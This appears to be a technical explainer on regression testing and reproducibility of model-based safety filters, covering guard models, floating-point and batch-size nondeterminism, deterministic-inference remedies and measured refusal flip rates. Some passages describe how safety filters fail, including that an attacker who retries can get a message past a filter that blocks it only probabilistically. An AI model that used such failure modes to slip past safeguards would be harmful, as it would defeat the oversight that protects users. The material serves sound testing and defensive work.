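# Regression testing and reproducibility for non-deterministic, model-based safety filters

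## What is being tested, and what counts as a regression?

A safety filter is software that reads a message, or an action that an AI agent proposes, and returns a verdict of allow or block. Developers place filters around chatbots and other products built on large language models because safety training does not reliably stop those models from producing harmful text. A filter can inspect the user's message before it reaches the model, or the model's reply before it reaches the user. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of filters against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), also covers filters that inspect the model's internal activity while it computes. When a filter blocks something, the user typically gets a stock refusal.

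Developers often change a filter by installing a newer model, rewording an instruction or making the filter stricter. After each change, they want to know whether the filter still gets right what it got right before. Software engineers check this with regression testing, but the method works poorly for learned filters because they can return different verdicts on the same message on different runs. A test may therefore pass or fail by chance.

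### Forms of safety filter

The simplest form is the rule-based check, which uses explicit code, patterns or logical conditions instead of a learned model. Wang and colleagues give the example of a personal-data detector that finds phone numbers and email addresses with regular expressions, a formal notation for text patterns. Such a check takes almost no compute, and anyone who can read the code can see why it fired, but it misses whatever its programmer did not foresee.

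A guard model is a learned model in the same role. Many guard models are classifiers, which turn a text into a number. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, write this as p = G(x), where x is a chatbot's reply and p, between 0 and 1, is the estimated probability that the reply is safe. The system then compares p with a threshold, the score at which allow becomes block. With the threshold at 0.5, a reply that scores 0.98 passes and a reply that scores 0.41 does not. The distance between score and threshold is the margin, here 0.48 and 0.09. (Some classifiers score harm instead of safety, and then it is the high scores that lead to a block.)

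Other guard models are language models that write out their verdict. Llama Guard, for instance, labels a text as unsafe and then names the category of harm. The two designs overlap, since Pinneri and Louizos also obtained scores from Llama Guard. Unlike the word "unsafe" alone, a score lets a tester see how close a message came to the opposite verdict.

A model can also generate a written verdict from a policy it is given as text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two freely downloadable models that take a policy and a piece of content and return a conclusion and the reasoning behind it. A conventional classifier is not given the policy. Instead, people use the policy to label thousands of examples, and the classifier learns it indirectly from what the examples with each label have in common. Changing the policy therefore means retraining the classifier, while a gpt-oss-safeguard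 user only has to edit the policy text.

For testing purposes, the filter includes the written policy, the output format and the reasoning effort setting as well as the model. Rewording one definition in the policy therefore creates a new version of the filter, even though the model's weights stay the same. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy with four parts (instructions, definitions, criteria for violating and non-violating content, and examples close to the boundary) and, based on early evidence, a length of 400 to 600 tokens, or word fragments. The developer also chooses whether the model returns a single 0 or 1, a record naming the rule that the content broke, or a record with a short rationale, and sets the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. Developers can also use policies they didn't write, such as the ready-made prompts OpenAI released with *Helping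 developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

Products often combine several checks, and a filter that uses both rules and guard models is called a hybrid filter. For example, an online shop's support chatbot might have a filter that checks every message in both directions, using one rule and one guard model. The rule blocks valid payment-card numbers. Its code looks for a run of digits of the right length and applies the Luhn checksum, an arithmetic test that card issuers use to catch typing errors. The dummy number 4111 1111 1111 1111 passes this test, but the same number with a final 2 fails. The guard model blocks encouragement of self-harm, which no list of patterns could capture. Either check is enough to block a message.

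This division of labour follows a principle that *The Stability Trap* (2026) proposes for a related task, using language models to mark other models' outputs. Code should check whatever it can verify, such as an exact string or a word count, and a model should handle only the rest. OpenAI splits the learned part further. For self-harm, it first runs small, fast classifiers to pick out any content on the subject, and a slower reasoning model then reviews what they find.

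### Regression testing in ordinary software

imbus' glossary entry *regression testing* gives two standard definitions. In the one from ISTQB, a body that certifies software testers, regression testing looks for defects that a change has introduced or uncovered in parts of the software that nobody touched. The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-1 defines it as testing after a modification to the item or to its operational environment, which is wider, since the environment can change while the code stays as it was. The practice exists because software parts depend on each other in ways that programmers overlook. NASA, in its software engineering handbook, warns that the repair of one defect can break an unrelated module that used to work.

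The tester keeps a reference set, a fixed collection of inputs, each labelled with the verdict the filter should give. For the shop's chatbot, it might contain the dummy card number (block), the same number with the wrong last digit (allow), a message telling a despairing customer that nobody would miss him (block) and a customer's complaint that the wait for her refund is killing her (allow). After every change, the tester runs the new version of the filter on the whole set and compares its verdicts with the labels. A regression is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong.

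Zhou (2026) argues in *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* that machine learning breaks two assumptions of traditional testing. The first is that software is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. The second is that the tester has a well-defined oracle, a way to determine which output is correct. The card rule still satisfies both assumptions because the same digits always give the same sum, and arithmetic determines whether that sum is correct. The self-harm model can't be relied on to satisfy either.

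When the first assumption fails, the cause of a test result is unclear. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes tests that pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the system, so the developer cannot tell a defect from sampling variation or a condition of the environment. The paper is about agents, which may take more than 40 steps on a task and can diverge at any of them. A guard model that returns one verdict has fewer chances to diverge, but a single failed test is just as ambiguous. The second assumption fails because reasonable people disagree about borderline messages, and a label records only somebody's judgment.

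Zhou proposes keeping the regression testing procedure but no longer requiring identical text. The tester freezes a suite of important cases, reruns it whenever the model, the prompt or the underlying documents change, and checks for broken constraints, such as a weakened refusal. The proposal has a single author and one supporting case study, and it leaves open how often to run each case.

### Repeatability, correctness and stability

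A filter is repeatable if it returns the same verdict when someone reruns it on the same input under the same conditions. If the shop's filter blocks the message to the despairing customer in only seven runs out of ten, it is not repeatable on that message. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* (Shyr, Ren and colleagues, 2025) takes this sense of repeatability from draft guidance by the US Food and Drug Administration. The guidance defines reproducibility as agreement under different conditions that the tester has specified in advance.

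Correctness means that the filter gives the right verdict. A filter that blocks "waiting for this refund is killing me" on every run is repeatable but wrong. What counts as right also depends on the scoring rule. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives accuracies of 46.3% and 43.6% for the two gpt-oss-safeguard models on an internal test with a strict rule. The models received several policies at once, and an input counted as correct only if the verdict matched the human label under every policy.

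Stability means that a harmless change of wording doesn't change the verdict. Pinneri and Louizos give the example of two refusals, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", which one guard model scored at 0.98 and 0.41. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter allows one and blocks the other. Neither contains anything harmful, so both should pass, although they are not strict synonyms because only the second mentions that the conversation is unsafe.

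A hypothetical example shows that a filter can have some of these properties without others. Suppose a tester runs each of four filters ten times on a message it should block, and ten times on a rewording with the same meaning.

| Filter | Blocks, original wording | Blocks, rewording | Repeatable | Correct verdicts | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | yes | 10 of 20 | no |
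| B | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | yes | 0 of 20 | yes |
| C | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | no | 12 of 20 | yes, as a rate |
| D | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | no | 14 of 20 | no |

Filter D is right most often, but it is neither repeatable nor stable. A tester who ran only the original wording once would always pass A and would pass D nine times in ten. Accuracy guarantees repeatability and stability only when the filter is right about every message on every run.

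Consistency and accuracy can also be unrelated in real models. Shyr and colleagues collected 912,000 answers to medical cases from three language models, with 100 runs for each combination of case, prompt and model, and found that neither repeatability nor reproducibility correlated with diagnostic accuracy. They measured consistency using the meaning of free-text answers and the models' token probabilities, so the result applies to allow-or-block verdicts only by analogy. Pinneri and Louizos trained guard models to give all paraphrases of a reply the average of their scores. Verdicts then flipped less often, but apparently because the training had pushed scores towards "safe" across the board, making the models more like filter B. Accuracy on a separate benchmark fell by about 1%.

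*The Stability Trap* warns of a problem that none of these properties covers. Model graders, which are language models that mark the outputs of a system under test, can consistently reach the same verdict based on made-up evidence. Inconsistent verdicts would at least be a sign to the user that something is wrong. Guard models that write a rationale can have a similar fault. OpenAI's report cautions that the reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy it was given.

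### Which changed verdicts are regressions?

A flip is a change of verdict on the same case between two runs, conditions or versions. Suppose the shop's filter blocked a message on Monday and allows it on Tuesday. The cause may be chance. Language models usually draw each token at random from a probability distribution, and small rounding differences in the computation can change the outcome even without a random draw. In that case, the flip is not a regression, because the filter has not changed and was already unreliable on that message on Monday.

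The serving setup, the hardware and software that run the model, is a less obvious cause. *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* (2025) lists infrastructure differences, sampling and floating-point arithmetic among the reasons identical inputs yield different outputs. Under the ISO definition, a move to new machines calls for rerunning the reference set. If the filter then persistently misses a message it used to block, it makes sense to call that a regression, even if the model file is unchanged. Variation that comes and goes with server load counts as chance variation.

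If a customer rephrases a complaint and the filter blocks the new version, the filter is unstable but has not got worse, because only the input changed. Testers need to distinguish the input from the filter. A guard model usually receives the message inside a template of instructions, and a developer who edits that template has changed the filter.

Most true regressions come from a new model, prompt, policy or threshold. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, measured them on a task close to that of a guard model. They asked five OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 generation to label online comments and GitHub discussions as toxic or not, using four prompts, and treated each of the ten pairs of models as a possible update. Across these updates, 10.9% of predictions went from correct to wrong. Much of this did not show in overall accuracy. One update raised accuracy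 on the online comments by 7.7 percentage points with the most detailed prompt, yet 1.8% of the predictions that had been correct became wrong. The effect of an update also depended on the prompt. A single update lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 67.1% with the plainest prompt but raised it from 73.3% to 77.4% with a prompt that included examples. The models are long out of date, and the counts include any predictions that changed by chance, so the figures show what can happen in an update, not how often it happens now.

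In some of those updates, OpenAI silently replaced the model behind an unchanged name, so developers were using a new version without having changed anything. A team that uses a hosted guard model updated this way can mistake a regression for random variation. If the team runs downloaded weights instead, as gpt-oss-safeguard allows, it at least knows when the model has changed.

Because single flips were so common, Ma and colleagues argue that a regression test should cover a slice of the data, such as all toxic comments about politics, and fail only when the slice's score drops by more than a set amount. A single message that the filter newly gets wrong is still a regression even if it triggers no alarm, and if that message encourages self-harm, it may be what the shop cares about. The card rule needs no such threshold, because one dummy number that slips through proves a fault in the code.

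A new threshold has the most predictable effects. If the shop lowers it from 0.5 to 0.4 on the safety scale, messages with scores between those values change from block to allow and all others keep their verdict, so a tester with stored scores can list the changed verdicts without running the model again. Whether a changed verdict is a regression depends on the message's label. Policy changes can alter the labels. For example, if the shop decides to let customers discuss their own past self-harm with the support staff, which the old policy forbade, messages that the filter used to block should now pass. A tester who keeps the old labels will record each of these intended changes as a regression.

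## Why can a filter give two verdicts on one input, and can this be engineered away?

Chance variation in a guard model has two sources, random draws and rounding differences. Developers can usually switch off the random draws with one setting. Rounding differences are harder to remove, and the remedies slow the model down, use more memory or reduce accuracy.

### Random sampling

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software divides the logits by a setting called the temperature, turns the results into probabilities with a standard formula called softmax, and draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities more even, so the software draws the most likely token less often.

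If a guard model answers with one token, "block" or "allow", and gives "block" a probability of 70% at temperature 1, it will block the message in about seven runs out of ten. Halving the temperature squares the odds, from 7:3 to 49:9, so the filter blocks the message 84% of the time. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token instead of sampling (greedy decoding), so the answer is "block" every time. Another common setting, top-p, restricts sampling to the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a limit. A limit of 0.6 would leave only "block" in this example.

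Sampling makes a chatbot's text more varied, and voting over several sampled solutions improves its accuracy on maths problems (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, *Stochastic CHAOS*, 2026). A filter that returns a single sampled verdict gets neither benefit.

Developers who want both sampling and repeatability can fix the seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws. However, *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) warns that a change in the order of computation can alter the sequence of random numbers even when the seed is fixed. SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models, has a sampling function that avoids this problem. According to *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), the function derives the randomness for each draw directly from the seed, so the same input and seed always give the same token.

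### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point formats, which have a fixed number of digits. The hardware rounds the result of each addition to the nearest number it can store, so the total can depend on the order of the additions. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format common in language-model serving. Between 1 and 2, BF16 can store only multiples of 1/128, so the next number after 1 is 1.0078125. Anything between 1 and the midpoint, about 1.0039, rounds down to 1.

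- Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which lies above the midpoint and rounds up to 1.0078125.
- Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which rounds down to 1 again.

The exact sum is 1.0043, so both results are slightly off. In FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer steps, the two orders agree for these numbers. A language model adds up long lists of products at every layer, and such small discrepancies carry through to the logits.

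### How other users' requests change the order

Serving software processes requests in batches, because handling them one at a time would leave most of the graphics processor (GPU) idle. The batch size depends on how many people are using the service. Kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU, can divide up a sum differently depending on the batch size. Gond and colleagues describe one common method, in which several groups of processor threads each add up part of a long sum and a further step combines their totals. Whether a kernel does this, and with how many parts, depends on the shape of the data. The additions for the same message can therefore happen in a different order when the service is busy than when it is quiet.

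*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He, 2025) identifies changes in batch size, which varies unpredictably with server load, as the main reason why hosted models give inconsistent output. A common earlier explanation was that parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the paper argues that a typical pass through a language model usually contains no operation in which that order matters.

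Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a control experiment that supports He. They put the same texts through a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, twice on their own and once in a batch of 32, and compared the most likely next token at 32,640 steps. The two solo runs agreed at every step, but the batched run differed from them at 62 steps (0.19%). In a separate comparison, batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave identical statistics, which suggests that the kernels added numbers in the same order for all three. The variation therefore seems to be between a few fixed alternatives rather than continuous noise.

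A test can easily miss this variation. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty used texts of 512 tokens, batching changed nothing at any batch size they tried. With texts of 384 tokens, it changed the gap between the two highest logits at about 54% of steps for batches of 8 and 16, but at none for batches of 32. Someone who tested only 512-token texts would conclude that the filter was repeatable, so a published flip rate means little without the text length and batch size.

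### Number format, hardware and expert routing

Yuan and colleagues measured how much token probabilities vary when only the computing set-up changes. They ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on maths and programming problems with greedy decoding, using two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They calculated the standard deviation of each chosen token's probability across set-ups, up to the point where the answers to a problem first differed. At a given batch size, the average standard deviation was between 0.27 and 0.59 percentage points in BF16, between 0.03 and 0.09 points in FP16, another 16-bit format, and close to zero in FP32. The results for MATH500, a set of maths problems, are typical.

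| Model | BF16, batch of 8 | BF16, batch of 32 | FP16, batch of 8 | FP16, batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.376 | 0.344 | 0.053 | 0.048 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.323 | 0.269 | 0.043 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.312 | 0.292 | 0.039 | 0.036 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.542 | 0.479 | 0.067 | 0.061 |

*Average standard deviation of the chosen token's probability, in percentage points.*

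The number format affects the spread far more than the batch size does. FP16 keeps three more binary digits than BF16, which makes its steps eight times finer, and the spreads in the table differ by a factor of seven to eight. Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger batches consistently reduce the spread. In their BF16 figures, the spread is lower at batch size 32 than at 8 in 18 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark, but the differences are small.

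The spread was also slightly larger on NVIDIA's A100 GPU than on its L40S. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) reports similar variation in four other models and on several kinds of GPU, including one made by Huawei. On Apple hardware, however, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty got identical results with and without batching. They infer that sensitivity to batch size comes from how the kernels are written and is not an unavoidable property of floating-point arithmetic.

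Mixture-of-experts models have an additional source of variation. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few experts with the highest scores. If two experts score almost equally, a rounding difference can change which one processes the token. Because the experts have different weights, the logits may then change by much more than an ordinary rounding error. Some designs also limit how many tokens an expert accepts per batch, so other users' messages can take a token's place. It is unclear how much variation this adds in practice. Yuan and colleagues tested only dense models, in which every token passes through the same weights, as did Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) in *MarginGate*, a study of rounding-induced token changes.

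### Sampling settings that do not take effect

Sometimes a model does not run at the temperature the developer set. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) covers 205 models, 33 of which offer no control over temperature. Twenty-seven of these are OpenAI models that reject the setting with an error, so the developer finds out. Anthropic's releases from Opus 4.7 onward either reject the setting or silently ignore it, and one Google model also ignores it. A further 25 models do not accept a seed.

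An intermediary can hide the fact that a model does not accept temperature 0. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave language models an economics exam through a gateway, a service that forwards requests to several providers. OpenAI's own interface rejects requests for temperature 0 on its reasoning models (models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer). The gateway accepted these requests, but the models sampled at their internal default. A team that used such a model as a filter through this gateway would wrongly think it was testing greedy decoding.

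*LLM Code Smells* (2026) warns that default temperatures differ between providers and may change over time. A filter that leaves the temperature unset could therefore become less consistent even if its code and model stay the same. As a simple check, developers can request a long answer several times. If the answers differ within the first few words, sampling is the likely cause, since rounding usually leaves at least the first dozen or so tokens unchanged.

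### From a rounding error to a verdict

Most rounding errors have no effect on a filter's verdict. To see which ones do, let *b* be the logit of "block", *a* the logit of "allow", and *g* = *b* − *a* the gap between them. If all other tokens have negligible probability, softmax gives

P(block) = e^b / (e^b + e^a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)).

This is the logistic function, which gives a probability of 50% at a gap of 0. Under greedy decoding, the filter therefore blocks when *g* is positive and allows when it is negative. A rounding difference *d* changes the gap to *g* + *d*, which flips the verdict only if *d* has the opposite sign to *g* and its magnitude is larger than the margin.

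Suppose that a busy server lowers the gap by 0.1 for two of the messages to the online shop's chatbot.

| Message | Gap, quiet server | P(block) | Gap, busy server | P(block) | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement of self-harm | 6.00 | 99.75% | 5.90 | 99.73% | block, block |
| "Waiting for this refund is killing me" | 0.05 | 51.2% | −0.05 | 48.8% | block, allow |

The same numerical error flips the verdict only on the near-tie. Random sampling also affects near-ties most. At temperature 1, the filter would let the first message through about once in 400 runs and the second in almost half of runs. If the developer sets the threshold at some other probability *t*, the critical gap becomes ln(*t*/(1 − *t*)). For a filter that blocks only above 90%, this gap is 2.2, and the messages most likely to flip are those that score around 90%.

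The formula also predicts that a small shift in the gap changes the probability P by about P(1 − P) times the shift. That factor is 0.25 when P is 50% and only 0.0025 when P is 99.75%. Fu and colleagues found broadly the same pattern, with considerable variation for probabilities between 10% and 90% and much less near 0 and 100%. The match is loose, because for a constant shift the formula predicts nearly three times as much variation at 50% as at 10%, while they found roughly the same amount from 10% to 90%.

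Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured the shifts in the gap directly, so we can estimate how close to 50% a message's probability must be for rounding to flip the verdict. The third column below comes from putting their figures into the logistic formula.

| Number format | Shift that 99.9% of steps stay within | Block probabilities at risk | Changed tokens in 32,640 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.375 | 41% to 59% | 320 |
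| FP16 | 0.047 | 48.8% to 51.2% | 45 |
| FP32 | 0.000055 | 49.999% to 50.001% | 0 |

These figures come from a very small model predicting ordinary text, so the range for a real guard model may be wider or narrower. Chu and colleagues recorded shifts in individual logits of up to 0.91 for Llama-3.1-8B and up to 4.21 for Qwen2.5-7B.

### Filters that reason in text

A classifier that returns a single score runs the model once, and rounding can change its verdict only if the score is close to the threshold. A guard model that writes out its reasoning chooses hundreds of tokens, and each choice affects all the later ones. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one set-up. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that word on.

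Gond and colleagues show how one differing token can change the rest of an answer. They used Llama-3.1-8B to answer 350 requests one at a time, then again while the server was handling other traffic. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but after that most pairs diverged almost immediately.

The longer an output is, the more chances there are for two runs to differ. Across five models, Chu and colleagues found that batching changed between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens, counting only positions before the answers had diverged. For Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems, the rate was 0.48%. If each token changed independently at that rate, a one-token verdict would change in 0.48% of cases, and a 200-token rationale would change somewhere in 62% of cases (1 − 0.9952^200). These estimates are rough because changes are concentrated at near-ties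 between candidate tokens, and because the rate was measured on maths solutions rather than filter outputs.

A filter's rationale can change without changing its verdict. When Yuan and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16, 99.6% of its responses to MATH500 problems differed somewhere between set-ups, but the standard deviation of its accuracy was only about 1 percentage point. On AIME'24, a set of 30 harder problems, the standard deviation was 9 points, compared with less than 2 for the two models that do not reason at length. Each AIME'24 problem is worth 3.3 points, so a few changed answers can produce a large standard deviation.

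A guard model's written reasoning can also hide how close a case was. Once the model has written that a message breaks a rule, it will probably give "block" a probability near 100%, even if a near-tie earlier in the reasoning could have led to the opposite conclusion. A tester who looks only at the final token's probability would mistake a borderline case for a clear one.

### What the remedies cost

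Greedy decoding removes random sampling at no extra cost, where the provider allows it. It does not affect floating-point rounding or make model graders fully consistent.

Higher precision reduces rounding errors. Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for anyone who relies on a single greedy run, but it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16, and a few long answers still diverge. For the DeepSeek-Qwen model on MATH500, they report the share of answers that diverged as 2.2% in one place and 5.8% in another. To save memory, they developed LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32, but in tests by Chu and colleagues on four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, it took about four and a half times as long as BF16. Full FP32 might still be practical for a team that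 runs a small guard model and reads one score per message.

Batch-invariant execution removes the dependence on other users' requests by making the kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. It works in the set-ups where researchers have tried it. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) reports one experiment in which it eliminated all 22 changed refusal labels among 55 selected cases. However, it slows processing because the kernels can no longer use the fastest method for each batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang's deterministic mode, compared with the 61.5% that Thinking Machines reported for its own version. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang processed 24% to 36% less text per second.

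In SGLang, one request that needs a repeatable answer also slows down every request in its batch. Gond and colleagues measured an output of 931 tokens per second with eleven ordinary requests, and 415 when one of the eleven needed a repeatable answer. The mode also removes only the differences caused by batching. A new type of GPU or a new software version can still change the arithmetic, and customers of a hosted model can't turn the mode on unless the provider offers it.

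Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, keeps the fast kernels and corrects their output afterwards. The server first generates a run of tokens, for example 64, as usual. It then recomputes them in one pass of fixed size, so the additions always happen in the same order. If the two versions agree, it releases the tokens. If they differ, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, takes the next token from the recomputed version, discards the rest and continues from there. It also replaces the model's stored intermediate results with the recomputed ones, since small errors in them could affect later tokens.

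Checking many tokens at once is much more efficient than generating them one by one, and requests that do not need repeatable answers skip the check. In the test with eleven requests, LLM-42 reached 911 tokens per second. When every request needed a repeatable answer, the server had to regenerate at most 11% of tokens, although on one dataset LLM-42 was 6% slower than SGLang's deterministic mode. These figures are all for one model, Llama-3.1-8B. A filter that answers with one token would not need the check, because LLM-42 already computes an answer's first token in a repeatable way.

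MarginGate, by Chu and colleagues, checks only the tokens at risk. After each step, it measures the gap between the two highest logits and calls the verifier if the gap is below a limit. The researchers raised the limit for each model until every answer in their tests matched the reference. They compared its extra running time with that of LLM-42, which checks every token.

| Model | Tokens that MarginGate checks | Extra time, MarginGate | Extra time, LLM-42 |
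|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.9% | 9.3% | 69.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.6% | 29.0% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15.1% | 23.9% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.2% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.5% | 84.5% | 72.0% |

For the reasoning model in the last row, selective checking was slower than checking everything. Near-ties are common in its output, and the prototype also restarts generation after each correction, which a finished version could avoid. In about 10% of the divergences, the competing token was not among the 50 likeliest, so a small gap between the top two tokens does not predict every divergence. The limits are also not guaranteed to hold for new inputs. For Llama-3.1-8B, the measured rounding errors suggested a limit of about 1.8, but even at 2.0 only 98.3% of answers matched, and the researchers had to raise it to 4.0.

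All these methods add work every time the model runs. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried instead to train a model so that near-ties become rarer. They added a penalty to the usual training objective that applies whenever the gap between the two highest logits is smaller than a target *m*:

loss = usual loss + λ · max(0, m − gap).

The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. With the target at twice the shift that 99.9% of steps stay within, the model trained with the penalty had 35% fewer changed tokens (128 instead of 197) than the same model after ordinary fine-tuning on the same maths problems. The share of answers that differed between solo and batched runs was 38.1% instead of 53.8%. Accuracy was 2.9 percentage points lower, at 33.1% instead of 35.9%, and smaller targets reduced it less. The worst cases remained, because training does not change the hardware's rounding errors and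 the penalty discourages small gaps without eliminating them. All the trained models had fewer than half a billion parameters, and the benefit did not extend to other kinds of text.

This method might suit a guard model because the model's task is narrow. But the penalty favors a wide gap whether or not the leading token is correct. For the refund complaint, it could turn a low-confidence false alarm into a high-confidence one.

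### Would a deterministic filter be enough?

Suppose the shop adopts greedy decoding and batch-invariant kernels, and the filter returns the same verdict on every rerun. If the gap for the refund complaint comes out at 0.05, the filter will wrongly block the complaint every time. If the fixed order of addition had given −0.05 instead, the filter would have allowed the complaint every time and passed the test. The tester would learn no more from ten reruns than from one, and a later change of GPU could reverse the verdict. The tester can guard against this by storing the score with the verdict. Fu and colleagues suggest that the token probabilities from a single run may be enough to estimate how sensitive an output is to rounding.

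Testing in a deterministic mode is also a problem if the live filter runs without it, because the test then uses an order of addition that the live filter may never use on customers' messages. LLM-42 makes this mismatch easy to create, since developers can request deterministic output for test traffic alone.

Joshi and colleagues object to determinism more generally, arguing that a language model defines a probability distribution over answers and that a single fixed answer hides the rest of it. They distinguish three goals: bit-for-bit identical output, the same frequencies of different outputs, and the same meaning or outcome. They think developers should prioritize the last two. They report that rare dangerous outputs appear only when a tester samples many times and varies the wording, so deterministic tests underestimate the risk. They add that determinism makes an attack reliably repeatable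 once found. Their evidence concerns text produced by chat models, not filter verdicts.

How much the point about rare outputs applies depends on how the filter runs in production. If it samples and lets a harmful message through in 5% of runs, a greedy test will miss those failures. If it is greedy and batch-invariant, those failures do not occur. The argument about attackers is weaker, because randomness also helps an attacker who can try again. If a filter has a 90% chance of blocking a message on each attempt, an attacker who sends it ten times has a 65% chance of getting it through at least once.

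Gond and colleagues argue instead that evaluation runs, safety audits and regression tests need bit-for-bit identical reruns. A developer looking for the cause of a wrong verdict has to reproduce it before changing anything. An auditor can replay a stored answer to see what the filter returned, but only an exact rerun can confirm that the stated model and settings produce that answer. SGLang's documentation for its deterministic mode, *Deterministic Inference*, also lists testing and debugging among the mode's uses. Joshi and colleagues themselves call bitwise determinism "extremely valuable" for debugging, regression testing and some audits, so the two groups disagree mainly about whether it should be the default.

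For testing, the two aims are compatible. LMSYS reports that SGLang's deterministic mode also works with sampling when each request carries its own seed. A tester can send the refund complaint with seeds 1 to 100, count how often the filter blocks it, and later rerun seed 37 exactly. Repeated greedy runs on a busy server are a poor way to estimate this block rate. A message with a block probability of 70% has a gap of 0.85, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty almost never saw a shift even half that large in BF16. Rounding would therefore hardly ever flip the verdict, although a filter that samples at temperature 1 would allow the message in three runs out of ten.

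## How often do safety verdicts change when nothing relevant has changed?

Rounding and sampling mostly flip near-ties, so the number of flips depends on how many of a filter's messages are near-ties. Testers can measure the flip rate by rerunning the same cases with nothing relevant changed and counting the flips. This rate is called the noise floor. Without knowing it, a tester who sees 20 flips after an update cannot tell whether something has gone wrong.

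The two most detailed studies each have a single author, and both measure whether a chat model refuses harmful requests, not whether a filter blocks them. Their headline figures are 24.9% and about 0.16%. Much of that gap comes from differences in what the studies varied and how they counted. Published reruns of actual filters are fewer and less detailed.

### Refusals at different temperatures and seeds

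In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful prompts to four chat models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The prompts came from two public collections, AdvBench (491) and HarmBench (385), and used no jailbreak tricks. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, as partial (limited help with warnings) or as compliance.

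To measure consistency, Larsen defines a Safety Stability Index (SSI), the share of a prompt's responses that carry its most common label:

SSI = max(refusals, partial answers, compliances) / number of responses.

One prompt asking for copyrighted content drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 compliances, so its SSI is 11/20 = 0.55. A prompt that always gets the same label has an SSI of 1, even if that label is compliance, and the lowest possible value with 20 responses is 0.35. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its SSI is below 0.8, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 responses agree. The flip rate is a stricter measure because one deviating response is enough for a prompt to count as a flip. A prompt with 19 refusals and one compliance counts, even though its SSI is 0.95.

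| Model | Temp. 0 | Temp. 0.3 | Temp. 0.7 | Temp. 1 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 |

*Percentage of prompts whose label changed at least once. Each temperature column covers five runs.*

The last column, which averages 24.9%, mixes runs at different temperatures. The other columns are more relevant to a team that runs its filter at one fixed temperature. They average 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

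Flip rates of this kind also grow with the number of runs. If a model gives an unusual label to a prompt in 5% of responses, five runs will show a flip 23% of the time and twenty runs 64% of the time. The chance that any two runs disagree does not depend on the number of runs. Larsen does not report this chance, but it can be estimated from the published figures. A prompt that flips within five runs usually splits 4–1 or 3–2. Five runs form ten pairs, of which four disagree in a 4–1 split and six in a 3–2 split, and the average SSI indicates how common each split is. By this estimate, two runs disagree on roughly 2% to 6% of prompts at temperature 0, depending on the model, and on 6% to 12% at temperature 1.

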